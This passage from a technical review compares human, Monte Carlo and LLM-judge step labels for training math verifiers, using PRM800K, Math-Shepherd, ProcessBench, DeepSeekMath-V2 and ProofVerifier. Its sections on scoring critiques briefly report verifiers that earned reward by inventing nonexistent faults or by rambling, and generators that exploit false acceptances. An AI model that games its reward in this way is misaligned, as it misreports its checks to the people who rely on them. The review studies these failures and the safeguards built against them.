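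However, the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. The outcome-trained one used 100 random solutions per problem, a set over ten times the size of PRM800K, which consists mostly of wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they trained every verifier on the same solutions, using models pretrained with about 200 times less compute. Paying people to label each new set would have cost too much, so they used the large step-trained verifier to label the solutions.

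A large verifier, trained to imitate human labels, supplied step labels to one group of small verifiers and a single mark per solution to another, while a third group learned from final-answer checks. Step labels produced the best verifiers at every training set size, from one solution per problem to 200. Single marks from the large verifier also worked better than final-answer checks, probably because it rejected some solutions that had reached the right answer by bad reasoning. This is the cleanest evidence here that step labels beat outcome labels, but the labels came from a model's imitation of human labeling rather than directly from people.

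Lightman and colleagues think scale explains most of the apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues' earlier result. In their small experiment, a few step labels and a great many outcome labels produced similar verifiers, and Uesato and colleagues had made roughly the same comparison. PRM800K has about 80 times as many step labels as the earlier project, and Lightman and colleagues also used a stronger base model and harder problems.

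### Choosing which solutions to label

Lightman and colleagues used the same setup to estimate the benefit of choosing carefully which solutions to label. They trained a small verifier on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. They then filled 80 percent of the training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers, and the rest with the highest-scoring solutions that remained. Judging by the slopes of the fitted lines, this was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random solutions.

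The large verifier again did the labelling, so the estimate is in labels, not hours of human work. Convincing mistakes are presumably harder for people to find as well. If each selected solution took an annotator 50 percent longer, the time saving would be about 1.7-fold, and smaller if annotators also made more mistakes on such solutions. The largest selected set fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because taking 200 of every 1,000 solutions made the selection less strict.

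Lightman and colleagues tried retraining the selecting verifier as new labels came in, but the process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting verifiers were no better. They had already retrained between rounds when collecting PRM800K, without evidence that it helped. They still expect some form of retraining to work.

### The Monte Carlo label

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaces the annotator with a model that tries to finish the solution. To label step i, the procedure is as follows.

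1. Cut the solution off after step i.
2. Have a continuing model finish it N times.
3. Compare each final answer a_j with the known answer a*.
4. Turn the results into a label.

The label can be soft or hard:

soft label = (number of continuations with a_j = a*) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one a_j = a*, and 0 otherwise

The project labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems this way, using eight continuations per step. Nobody read the steps, but people had written the problems and their answers.

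Two examples, each with eight continuations, show how the label can fail on both wrong and correct steps. The first is line 5 of the fraction problem introduced at the start, where the generator wrote 5x = 6x − 7 instead of 5x = 6x − 14. Suppose three of the continuations correct this error and reach the right answer, 14. The second is a correct first step in a problem so hard that none of the continuations solves it.

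| Step | Successful continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step in an easy problem | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | right |
| Correct step in a hard problem | 0 of 8 | 0 | wrong |

Both hard labels are wrong. The soft labels are no better: the wrong step scores higher than the correct one, so no threshold would label both steps correctly.

More continuations don't solve this. If each one succeeds with probability q, the hard label will be "right" with probability

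1 − (1 − q)^N

Sampling more continuations makes a correct step less likely to be marked wrong, but it also makes a wrong step more likely to be marked right. If the model reaches the right answer in 2 percent of continuations from a correct step (q = 0.02), that step gets marked wrong 85 percent of the time with eight continuations and 27 percent of the time with 64. If the model reaches the right answer in 5 percent of continuations from a wrong step, that step gets marked right 34 percent of the time with eight continuations and 96 percent of the time with 64.

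Using a stronger model to continue the solution involves a similar trade-off, because it solves more of the hard problems but also recovers from more mistakes. The label depends on that model's ability rather than the annotator's. It is wrong when the model is too weak to finish the solution from a correct step, or strong enough to reach the right answer despite an incorrect one.

*Math-Shepherd* compared its automatic hard labels with human labels for 160 GSM8K steps. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were right for 86 percent of the steps. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which the paper attributes to wrong steps being labeled as right.

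Verifiers trained on these labels were still useful. When one selected the best of 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 44.5 percent of MATH problems were solved, compared with 40.4 percent for an outcome-trained verifier and 39.4 percent for a majority vote. Both verifiers used the same answer keys, so the Monte Carlo procedure improved accuracy without more human input, though it required much more computation.

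The MATH verifier also beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels, but this isn't evidence that the automatic labels were more accurate. The test solutions came from open models, while PRM800K's annotators had marked solutions from GPT-4, and the automatically labelled set was four times as large. *Math-Shepherd* offers these differences as the likely reasons for the result. The first reason fits the experiments of Kang and colleagues, in which a verifier trained on the generator's own texts did better than one trained on another model's.

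### Right answers with wrong steps

Testing whether a verifier can locate errors requires solutions in which people have already found the first mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models for problems from GSM8K, MATH and the Olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they worked more slowly and produced worse labels when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

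For ProcessBench, three annotators marked each solution. If they disagreed, more joined until three had given the same verdict, up to a limit of five annotators. About 30 percent of the solutions never got three matching verdicts and were left out. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators all agreed on only 48 percent. ProcessBench therefore tests verifiers on mistakes that experts can agree about, and probably leaves out many of the hardest cases.

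Its most important finding concerns solutions with the right final answer.

| Problem set | Right answers that contained a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5 |
| MATH | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8 |

On easy problems, a right answer is good evidence of right reasoning, but on the hardest problems, a right answer from these generators was almost no evidence of it. This probably helps explain why step labels made less difference in Uesato and colleagues' experiments than in Lightman and colleagues'. It also makes the Monte Carlo label less reliable on hard problems, because that label counts every continuation with the right answer as a success, even if the reasoning is wrong.

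ProcessBench scores a verifier by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must identify the first wrong step, and its accuracy on flawless ones, so a verifier that approves everything scores 0. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5 over the benchmark's four problem sets, while the released Math-Shepherd verifier averaged 31.5. General models without special training for the task did well if they could reason at length before answering. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. By late 2024, a good reasoning model judged these solutions better than a small verifier trained on the largest public set of human step labels.

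### People, an LLM judge and continuations compared

The most direct comparison of the three sources of step labels is *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at Alibaba. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter verifiers on differently labelled sets. They made Monte Carlo labels for 860,000 solutions, then had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judge each step of the same solutions. They took human labels from PRM800K and also included the public Math-Shepherd set.

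| Labels | Best of 8 (%) | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd set | 64.3 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's solutions | 65.9 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge, Qwen's solutions | 65.3 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 64.9 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

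The four verifiers scored within 1.6 points of one another in best-of-8 selection, and all did worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2. They differed much more in how well they located errors. The verifier trained on human labels did best overall with the smallest training set, and its advantage was largest on Olympiad problems, although PRM800K contains none of these.

Only the two middle rows compare labels fairly, because only they use the same solutions. The verifier trained on the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher on average than the one trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels. It scored lower on GSM8K but 20 points higher on OlympiadBench, where the continuing model would most often fail to finish from a correct step. The verifiers' mistakes fit that explanation. On OlympiadBench, the Monte Carlo verifier accepted only 41 percent of the flawless solutions, while the judge-trained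 one accepted 97 percent. The verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd set fits the explanation less well, because it accepted 94 percent of the flawless solutions but located only 7 percent of the errors.

The human labels' 10-point lead over the judge is harder to interpret. PRM800K's solutions came from a different generator, and the selection described above had filled the set with convincing mistakes. Either difference could account for part of the lead.

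The two measures disagree because best-of-N selection gives full credit for a right answer even when a step is wrong, so a verifier may lose points for correctly rejecting such a solution. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the PRM800K verifier located the error 38 percent of the time and the Math-Shepherd verifier 4 percent. Zhang and colleagues also found that several public PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, where the answer usually is, in more than 40 percent of solutions. These models had therefore partly become outcome verifiers.

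Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the two automatic labels, from continuations and from the judge, put the first error in the same place. This left about 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions. A verifier trained on those located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Trained on a larger set, filtered from 3 million examples to 1.5 million, the 7-billion-parameter verifier averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points above the PRM800K verifier and 12 above the judge that had helped to label its data.

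Agreement filtering probably works because the two labellers fail for different reasons. The continuing model may reach the right answer despite a bad step that the judge would catch, and the judge may accept a bad step that leads every continuation to a wrong answer. The filter doesn't remove mistakes that both labellers make. The method also needed about 500,000 problems with known answers, and human labels in ProcessBench to show that it had worked.

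Soft and hard labels produced similar verifiers before filtering, probably because both were so noisy, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Requiring more successful continuations before labelling a step "right" made the verifiers worse, so Zhang and colleagues recommend accepting a step after a single success. This rule accepts many wrong steps that a continuation later recovers from, but a stricter one would reject even more correct steps on hard problems.

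### Repairing the labels

Other teams have tried to correct Monte Carlo labels without a judge as large as Qwen's. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from four small models with the human labels in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the first error too early occurred mostly on problems that the model continuing the solution rarely solved. Labels placed the error too late when the model corrected a mistake and carried on. With the stronger models, these late labels were most common on problems the model usually solved.

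Their correction starts from the share of its own fresh attempts at the problem that the model gets right, SC. They divide a step's soft label c by this share:

corrected label = min(c / SC, 1)

Suppose three of eight continuations succeed, so c = 0.375. If the model normally solves the problem half the time, the corrected label is 0.75, and the step looks fairly harmless. If the model normally solves it 90% of the time, the corrected label is 0.42, and the step is probably harmful.

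Ding and colleagues apply these corrected labels only to the two steps before the apparent first error, where the true error often is, and keep hard labels elsewhere. Labelling every step of a ten-step solution would take 80 continuations, so they save computation by running continuations only on solutions with wrong answers. Solutions with right answers go into the training set as they are if the model finds the problem easy.

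*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses rescued mistakes directly. An LLM judge checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If it did, the continuation no longer counts as a success. In the fraction problem, this would remove all three successes and correctly mark line 5 as wrong. The judge can't help when a step is correct but no continuation from it succeeds. For those cases, Xie and colleagues train a verifier, replace any label that differs from the verifier's score by more than a set amount, and train again. This could entrench the verifier's mistakes if the initial labels are poor, so they run the judge first.

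They also compared the labels with human ones on test solutions from PRM800K. Ordinary Monte Carlo hard labels matched the annotators' on 61 to 67 percent of steps, depending on which model continued the solutions, and a 32-billion-parameter model did no better than much smaller ones trained for mathematics. When a 14-billion-parameter judge corrected the labels, the range was 67 to 71 percent. Both ranges are far below the 86 percent reported for *Math-Shepherd*, whose check used easier problems. The verifier improved much more than the labels did, with its ProcessBench average rising from 30.4 with the ordinary labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 after retraining.

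Both repairs slightly beat PRM800K on average. The breakdown is less flattering to them.

| Verifier (7 billion parameters) | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 52.5 |
| Ding and colleagues | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 51.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 57.4 | 50.5 |
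| Zhang and colleagues, filtered | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

When GSM8K is excluded, the human labels slightly outperform both repairs. The repaired verifiers also reject far too many good solutions to hard problems. Ding's verifier accepted 48 percent of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions, while the PRM800K verifier accepted 87 percent. Only the method based on agreement with a large judge clearly beat the human labels on every set.

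### Verifiers that need few step labels

Choosing which solutions to label is still worthwhile when the labels come from an expensive model instead of a person. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier with several output layers, each giving its own probability that a step is right. The verifier sends a solution to the labeller if, at any step up to the first apparent error, the average probability is too close to one half or the output layers disagree too much. It skips all other solutions.

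The labeller was QwQ-32B. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method, ActPRM, needed only half the labels to match the results of training on the full set. Duan and colleagues then filtered more than a million solutions, kept about 60 percent, and reached 75.0 on ProcessBench. They estimated that models generated 6 percent as many words to label the data as they did for Qwen's filtered verifier, but this is a poor guide to how much annotators' time the method would save. Choosing solutions by uncertainty doesn't require a known answer, whereas Lightman's search for convincing wrong solutions does. But Duan and colleagues chose their cut-offs by comparing ProcessBench scores, so they used human step labels to help tune the method as well as to test it.

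Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used a small number of human labels to train ThinkPRM, a verifier that writes out a check of each step before giving a verdict. A reasoning model wrote the example checks, and the team kept only those whose verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K. This left about 1,000 checks, which used roughly 8,000 step labels, or 1 percent of PRM800K. ThinkPRM did better on ProcessBench than ordinary verifiers trained on all of PRM800K, and beat them by 8 percent on graduate-level science questions and by 4.5 percent on programming problems.

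Here the human labels filter what a model has written, and the verifier learns the reasoning from the model's text. This needs far fewer labels, but it relies on a base model that can already reason at length, so the other 99 percent of PRM800K may still have been useful when Lightman and colleagues collected it.

Implicit process rewards need no step labels at all. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a language model π on outcome labels so that a whole solution's score is β log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is a fixed reference model and β a constant. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its parts, so the score can be split up, and step t receives

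r_t = β log [π(step t | earlier steps) / π_ref(step t | earlier steps)]

A step gets a high score if training on outcomes has made it more probable. The human input is the answer key. Early results at locating errors were poor. EurusPRM-Stage1, a verifier from this line of work, averaged 31.2 on ProcessBench in tests by Zhang and colleagues and accepted only 42 percent of the flawless GSM8K solutions.

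More recent work hasn't removed the need for step labels either. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a method that improved on a conventionally supervised PRM by 9.2 percent on ProcessBench and beat Qwen's filtered verifier on the MATH problems. Qwen's verifier still did best overall because it was trained on many more step labels. A verifier trained on pseudo-labels, automatic guesses that replace real step labels, scored very low. All of these methods are also tested on ProcessBench, so measuring whether they can locate errors depends on its annotators.

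### Whether step labels are necessary in principle

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether outcome labels contain enough information to replace step labels. In their setting, a generator takes H steps, each step earns a reward, and the outcome is the total. They compare a learner given every reward with one given only the total, and prove that the second needs no more data than the first to learn a good generator, apart from a factor polynomial in H.

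The result relies on the standard assumptions that the data adequately cover the situations a good generator would encounter and that the set of functions the learner considers includes a suitable one. The theorem is also about the number of examples, not the amount of computation. Even a polynomial factor can be large. If it were H², to take a purely illustrative value, a learner might need 100 times as many ten-step solutions with outcome labels as with step labels. Outcome labels could still cost less in total where a program supplies them. The need for more solutions is also compatible with Lightman's finding that step labels work better when the number of solutions is the same.

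The theorem concerns generators and assumes that the outcome is what matters, so it doesn't imply that outcome labels can train a verifier to locate errors. If a solution with a wrong step and a right answer receives full marks, the total isn't the sum of marks for correct steps, and more such totals won't reveal the mistake. The ProcessBench figures suggest that this problem is minor for GSM8K but serious for Olympiad mathematics.

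Jia and colleagues also prove that a policy's advantage function can serve as an ideal step reward for improving a generator. A step's advantage is the chance of success after the step minus the policy's usual chance of success from the point before it. In the earlier examples, suppose that seven of eight continuations succeeded before line 5. The wrong step lowered the success rate from 7/8 to 3/8, so its advantage was −0.5. The correct step on the hard problem left the rate at 0, so its advantage was 0. Advantage therefore ranks the correct step above the wrong one, which the soft labels didn't. SCAN uses a similar idea when it divides by the usual success rate. However, a correct step can still have a negative advantage if it leads to an approach with which the generator succeeds less often.

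### Which comparisons are like for like

A fair comparison of human and automatic labels would use the same set of solutions and the same base model for both, but few of these experiments come close to that.

| Comparison | Same solutions? | Sources of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, steps and outcomes | No | People; answer key |
| Lightman and colleagues, large verifiers | No | People; answer key |
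| Lightman and colleagues, small verifiers | Yes | A verifier trained on human labels; answer key |
| *Math-Shepherd* and PRM800K | No | Continuations; people |
| Zhang and colleagues, two automatic labels | Yes | Continuations; LLM judge |
| Zhang and colleagues, human and automatic labels | No | People; continuations or LLM judge |

None of these experiments compares two verifiers trained on the same solutions, one with human labels and the other with labels from an LLM judge or a model that continues the solutions. PRM800K is public, so this experiment would need no new human labels. It would show how much of the human labels' advantage comes from the annotators' judgement and how much from the choice of solutions. The experiment could also use a far better judge than those used so far, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Human labels might no longer have an advantage over labels from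 a current model.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with short, known answers. The exceptions are Lightman's physics and chemistry exams and ThinkPRM's science and programming tests, but both used step labels from mathematics for training. A legal argument or a proof has no short answer to check, so computing a Monte Carlo label for one requires another way to tell which continuations succeeded. An LLM judge can label such work, but the best evidence here for using one comes from combining it with answer keys.

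## Training pipelines that ration human labels

Proofs have no answer key, so labelling thousands of them means either paying experts to read them or finding out when a model's verdict is accurate enough to use instead. Since late 2025, several projects have combined the two by having experts read a small part of the material and models label the rest. The quality of the labels then depends heavily on which part the experts read.

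### Scoring the critique as well as the proof

The DeepSeekMath-V2 project of November 2025 started from 17,503 competition problems, chiefly ones that ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised each one over several rounds, because its first attempts tended to be short and error-prone. Experts scored a random sample, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Shao and colleagues then trained a verifier to write a critique of each proof, followed by a score s′. Apart from a check on the format, its reward was

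1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's score.

A verifier can get this reward even when its critique is wrong. If a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case, a verifier that instead reports a nonexistent algebra error and gives 0.5 gets full reward. Experts therefore also scored a set of critiques on whether the reported faults existed and justified the verifier's score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict the experts' scores, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. A verifier that invented a fault now got little reward, even if it scored the proof correctly.

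On held-out proofs, the average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Experts might have seen a smaller improvement in the critiques, because the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier.

### An automatic rule and its blind spot

At first, experts labelled new proofs with help from the verifier, which flagged possible faults. Shao and colleagues later automated this step too, using a rule with three settings, n, m and k.

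1. The verifier writes n separate critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a fault m times. The critique counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, the proof gets that score. If no critique with a fault is valid, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

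The table applies the rule to four invented proofs with n = 4, m = 3 and k = 2.

| Proof | Scores in the four critiques | Result of the checks | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | Both zeros confirmed | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | The 0.5 rejected | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 0 | The zero confirmed | None |
| D | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Both 0.5s confirmed, the zero rejected | None |

Read literally, the rule counts only critiques with the lowest score, so Proof D gets no label even though two valid critiques agree on its score.

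More critiques catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. If each critique of a flawed proof has a 30 percent chance of finding a fault that the meta-verifier confirms, four critiques will all miss 24 percent of the time, and sixteen will all miss 0.3 percent of the time. If each critique of a correct proof has a 2 percent chance of reporting a false fault that survives the checks, sixteen critiques will produce at least one such fault 28 percent of the time and at least two 4 percent of the time. Setting k to 2 protects most correct proofs from a low score but leaves about 24 percent of them without a label.

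These figures assume that the critiques err independently. If the verifier can't detect a certain kind of fault, every critique misses it and the proof gets a 1, however large n is.

This rule replaced annotators entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they don't report the agreement rate or the number of proofs checked. It would be especially useful to know whether experts reread proofs that had received a 1, since any flaw that the automatic checks all missed would be in those proofs.

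The competition results give some indirect reassurance about the verifier. Experts assessed the system's best proofs for 24 problems from three contests and judged 20 of the problems fully solved, including 11 of 12 on the 2024 Putnam. The proofs of the solved problems had all passed 64 verification attempts. On the unsolved problems, the generator usually identified real faults in its own work. These results are good evidence of how well the verifier judges the system's best proofs after a long search, but weaker evidence of how well it judges the ordinary proofs that make up a training set.

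### Auditing batches instead of proofs

A second project, *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reported its human checks in far more detail. The researchers sorted model-written proofs into batches, each with one source of problems, one generator and one way of prompting it. The generator was prompted to solve a problem from scratch, rewrite a reference proof in its own words, or fill in key steps that the researchers had deleted from a reference proof.

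Each proof received five verdicts, three from DeepSeek-R1 and one each from GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pipeline kept a proof only if all five agreed. People then audited a sample from each batch in three rounds, which together covered about 2.5 percent of the batch. The unanimous verdicts had to match the human ones at least 75 percent of the time in the first round, 80 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third. If a batch failed any round, the team discarded the whole batch.

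Of 30 batches, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3 percent. The final training set has 20,904 examples.

The comparison between people and models covers only 396 proofs across the 18 accepted batches, or 22 per batch. A batch with a true agreement of 85 percent would reach 90 percent on a sample of 22 about one time in three. Choosing batches by their audit scores also favours those whose samples happened to show higher agreement than the full batch, so the true average is probably a little below 94.3 percent.

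In the worst of the rejected batches, the unanimous verdicts matched the human ones only half the time, and most of the mismatches were proofs that all five verdicts had wrongly rejected. In another, people found faults in 6 of the 19 proofs that the models had unanimously accepted. Filled-in proofs failed the audit in 7 of 11 batches, compared with 5 of 19 for the other two methods. Yang and colleagues describe the errors in filled-in proofs as harder to notice and closer to the mistakes people make. The audits therefore removed many of the proofs with the subtlest errors along with the bad labels.

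The human verdicts can also be wrong. Four undergraduates judged a related set of 864 proofs in about six minutes per proof, including two readings and a third when the first two disagreed. Labeling for Hard2Verify took two and a half hours per solution, partly because it included a verdict on every step. Even so, a quick reader can easily miss a fault that five model verdicts also missed.

### Testing the twelvefold saving

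Yang and colleagues estimate that their audits reduced human work more than twelvefold. Labelling the 864 proofs had taken about 90 hours, or roughly 100 hours per thousand. To be cautious, they halved this rate and estimated that labelling the whole training set by hand would take at least 1,200 hours, while the audits took under 100. But at 50 hours per thousand, the set's 20,904 examples would take about 1,045 hours, not 1,200.

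Many of the examples also needed no annotator. Only 15,076 are model-written proofs of the kind the pipeline labels, and most of the others are official solutions or deliberately worthless proofs such as refusals.

| Basis for the estimate | Hours by hand | Saving if the audits took 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1,200 | 12-fold |
| All examples, 50 hours per thousand | 1,045 | 10-fold |
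| Model-written proofs, 50 hours per thousand | 754 | 7.5-fold |
| Model-written proofs, at the measured rate | 1,570 | 16-fold |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison. The auditors checked 861 proofs in all, which would take about 90 hours at the measured rate, so they seem to have worked at that rate, not the halved one. The reported saving is therefore about right, although the arithmetic behind it is wrong.

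The labels were good enough that training on them improved both verifiers. On 238 test proofs with two human labels each, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.4 percent for the 32-billion-parameter verifier and from 71.6 to 76.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one. The test set included proofs on which the models had disagreed. After training, the smaller verifier accepted about 90 percent of the good proofs but still caught only about 57 percent of the flawed ones, up from 44 percent.

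Yang and colleagues also tested a verifier built on the same 8-billion-parameter model but trained on about 3,000 fully human-labelled proofs from another project, the Open Proof Corpus.

| Verifier | ProofVerifier test set (%) | Open Proof Corpus test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 70.8 |
| Trained on about 3,000 human labels | 64.6 | 82.0 |
| Trained on ProofVerifier's labels | 76.8 | 75.7 |

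On each test set, the verifier from the same project scored highest. Training on ProofVerifier's labels improved the model's results on both sets, whereas training on the human-labelled proofs made them worse on one. The proofs differed as well as the labels, so this doesn't show that model labels are better than human ones. Using proofs from several prompting methods seems to have helped. Accuracy fell by 6.9 points when the team used only one method, though that also removed two thirds of the data.

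With only right-or-wrong labels, verifiers could earn reward for a correct verdict regardless of their reasoning, the same problem that Shao and colleagues had found. Verifiers that rambled and repeated themselves could still reach the correct verdict, and rewarding such answers made them more common until training collapsed. Yang and colleagues used another model to detect garbled reasoning and withhold the reward. It flagged 0.6 to 2 percent of answers over one stretch of training. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this model did not check the mathematics, so a fluent critique of a nonexistent error could still earn full reward.

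### What a unanimous vote keeps

Requiring a unanimous vote removes most random mistakes, but it keeps mistakes that all the judges share and discards many proofs that are hard for them.

In a hypothetical example, five judges check 1,000 proofs. On 700 easy proofs, each judge is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. On 250 hard ones, each is right 60 percent of the time. The last 50 contain a trap, and all five judges get them wrong.

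| Kind of proof | Before the filter | After the filter | Wrong labels after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 542 | 0 |
| Hard | 250 | 22 | 3 |
| Trap | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A single judge would mislabel 18.5 percent of the original proofs, and the filter cuts the error rate to 8.6 percent. But it also cuts hard proofs from a quarter of the set to under 4 percent, and nearly all the remaining errors are traps. A verifier trained on the filtered set would get few hard proofs and would learn the judges' shared mistake from consistently wrong labels. ProofVerifier's judges could well share mistakes too, because three of its five verdicts came from one model and all three judging models had also written some of the proofs.

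In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used models to extract about 380,000 proof exercises from 2,118 textbooks, and trained generators on them. To grade the generators' answers to new textbook problems, they had GPT-5.6 Luna review each answer eight times against a reference solution, and rejected the answer if any review reported an error. These verdicts were used to test generators, not to train a verifier, but the method is close to those used to label training data.

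Experts with doctorates in mathematics or comparable qualifications then judged 600 answers without seeing the model's verdicts. Fang and colleagues picked 150 answers from each level of agreement and weighted the results by how common each level was.

| Reviews that found no error | Share of all answers (%) | Answers that experts accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3 | 91.3 |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8 | 68.4 |
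| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1 | 22.1 |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8 | 2.8 |

Overall, they report 8.7 percent false acceptances, the share of accepted answers that experts considered wrong, and 18.1 percent false rejections, the share of rejected answers that experts considered right. Error rates are more usually given as shares of all wrong answers and all right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the model would accept about 423, of which 37 are wrong, and reject about 577, of which 104 are right. It therefore accepts about 7 percent of all wrong answers and rejects about 21 percent of all right ones.

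Also accepting answers with seven clean reviews would add 78 answers, 53 of them right. Wrong answers would then make up about 12 percent of those accepted, and right answers about 10 percent of those rejected. The stricter rule makes sense for a reward, because a generator can learn to exploit false acceptances. For a training set, leaving out these 78 answers would be better than labeling them all "wrong", since most are right.

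Keeping only the answers with either eight clean reviews or no clean reviews would leave 74 percent of them, and about 94 percent of their labels would be right. That accuracy is very close to the agreement in ProofVerifier's accepted batches.

The experts didn't always agree either. Two of them gave the same verdict on 89.4 percent of a sample of 180 answers, many of them contested. When both rejected an answer, they named the same first faulty step only 53 percent of the time. Experts also disagree more when the marks are finer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts mark 48 Olympiad solutions with planted errors. On a scale from 0 to 7, their marks were identical 58 percent of the time and within one point 85 percent of the time.

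### Sending the uncertain cases to experts

A vote can also be used to find the cases that most need an expert. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale. Its verifier reads a short solution that a language model has condensed from the generator's full chain of thought. The short solution leaves out the false starts, which makes the reasoning easier for both people and models to check.

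The verifier then looks for the first wrong step several times, and its consistency is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. For example, if it finds no error in four of ten attempts, picks step 4 in three and picks step 6 in three, its consistency is 0.4. The team sent experts solutions with consistency below 0.25 in the first stage and below 0.5 in the second, then retrained the verifier on the experts' labels. These solutions made up 80 percent of those selected. The team picked the other 20 percent at random from solutions on which the verifier was consistent, because a verifier can give the same wrong answer every time. DeepSeek's rule does not include a similar random sample of proofs that pass every check.

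Three experts judged each solution with a reference solution at hand. The team kept the label if all three found no error, or if at least two placed the error within two steps of each other. Annotators were allowed to ignore a flaw that two or three sentences would fix. These rules produce cleaner labels, but they drop cases where experts disagree. Wu and colleagues then removed more ambiguous cases before reinforcement learning, so the pipeline still lost some of the hardest material, though at a later stage than ProofVerifier did.

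This form of rationing takes a lot of expert time. The project collected more than 40,000 expert-labelled solutions, which required at least 120,000 readings. Assuming three minutes per reading, that would take 6,000 hours.

On the project's own test set, without reference solutions, the share of solutions for which the verifier gave exactly the right verdict or error location changed as follows.

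| Verifier (32 billion parameters) | Exactly right (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 61.7 |
| After the first stage | 60.9 |
| After the second stage | 64.4 |
| Final version | 71.9 |

The first stage brought no improvement, and most of the gain came at the end. The main experiments didn't include a verifier trained on randomly chosen solutions, so it isn't clear how much focusing on uncertain cases helped. On ProcessBench, the final version scored 80.9 percent by the same measure, while the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 84.7 percent.

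Wu and colleagues then applied the verifier to 674,000 mathematics solutions from a public training set, all of which had passed a check of their final answers. For 53,700 of them, the verifier reported an error in at least six of eight attempts. Experts examined 50 of these and confirmed that 44, or 88 percent, were faulty. This suggests that about 7 percent of the whole set has faulty reasoning, though with only 50 cases the figure could plausibly be from 6 to 7.6 percent. The estimate is a minimum because nobody looked for errors among the solutions that the verifier had passed. In two of the six false alarms, a poor summary had introduced a gap that the verifier then counted as an error in the solution.

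### Labels from a proof assistant

Labels can also come from a proof assistant such as Lean, so people have to check only the formal statement, not the steps. That check still matters because a statement can contain impossible assumptions. If n is declared a natural number and then assumed to be less than 0, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such n exists.

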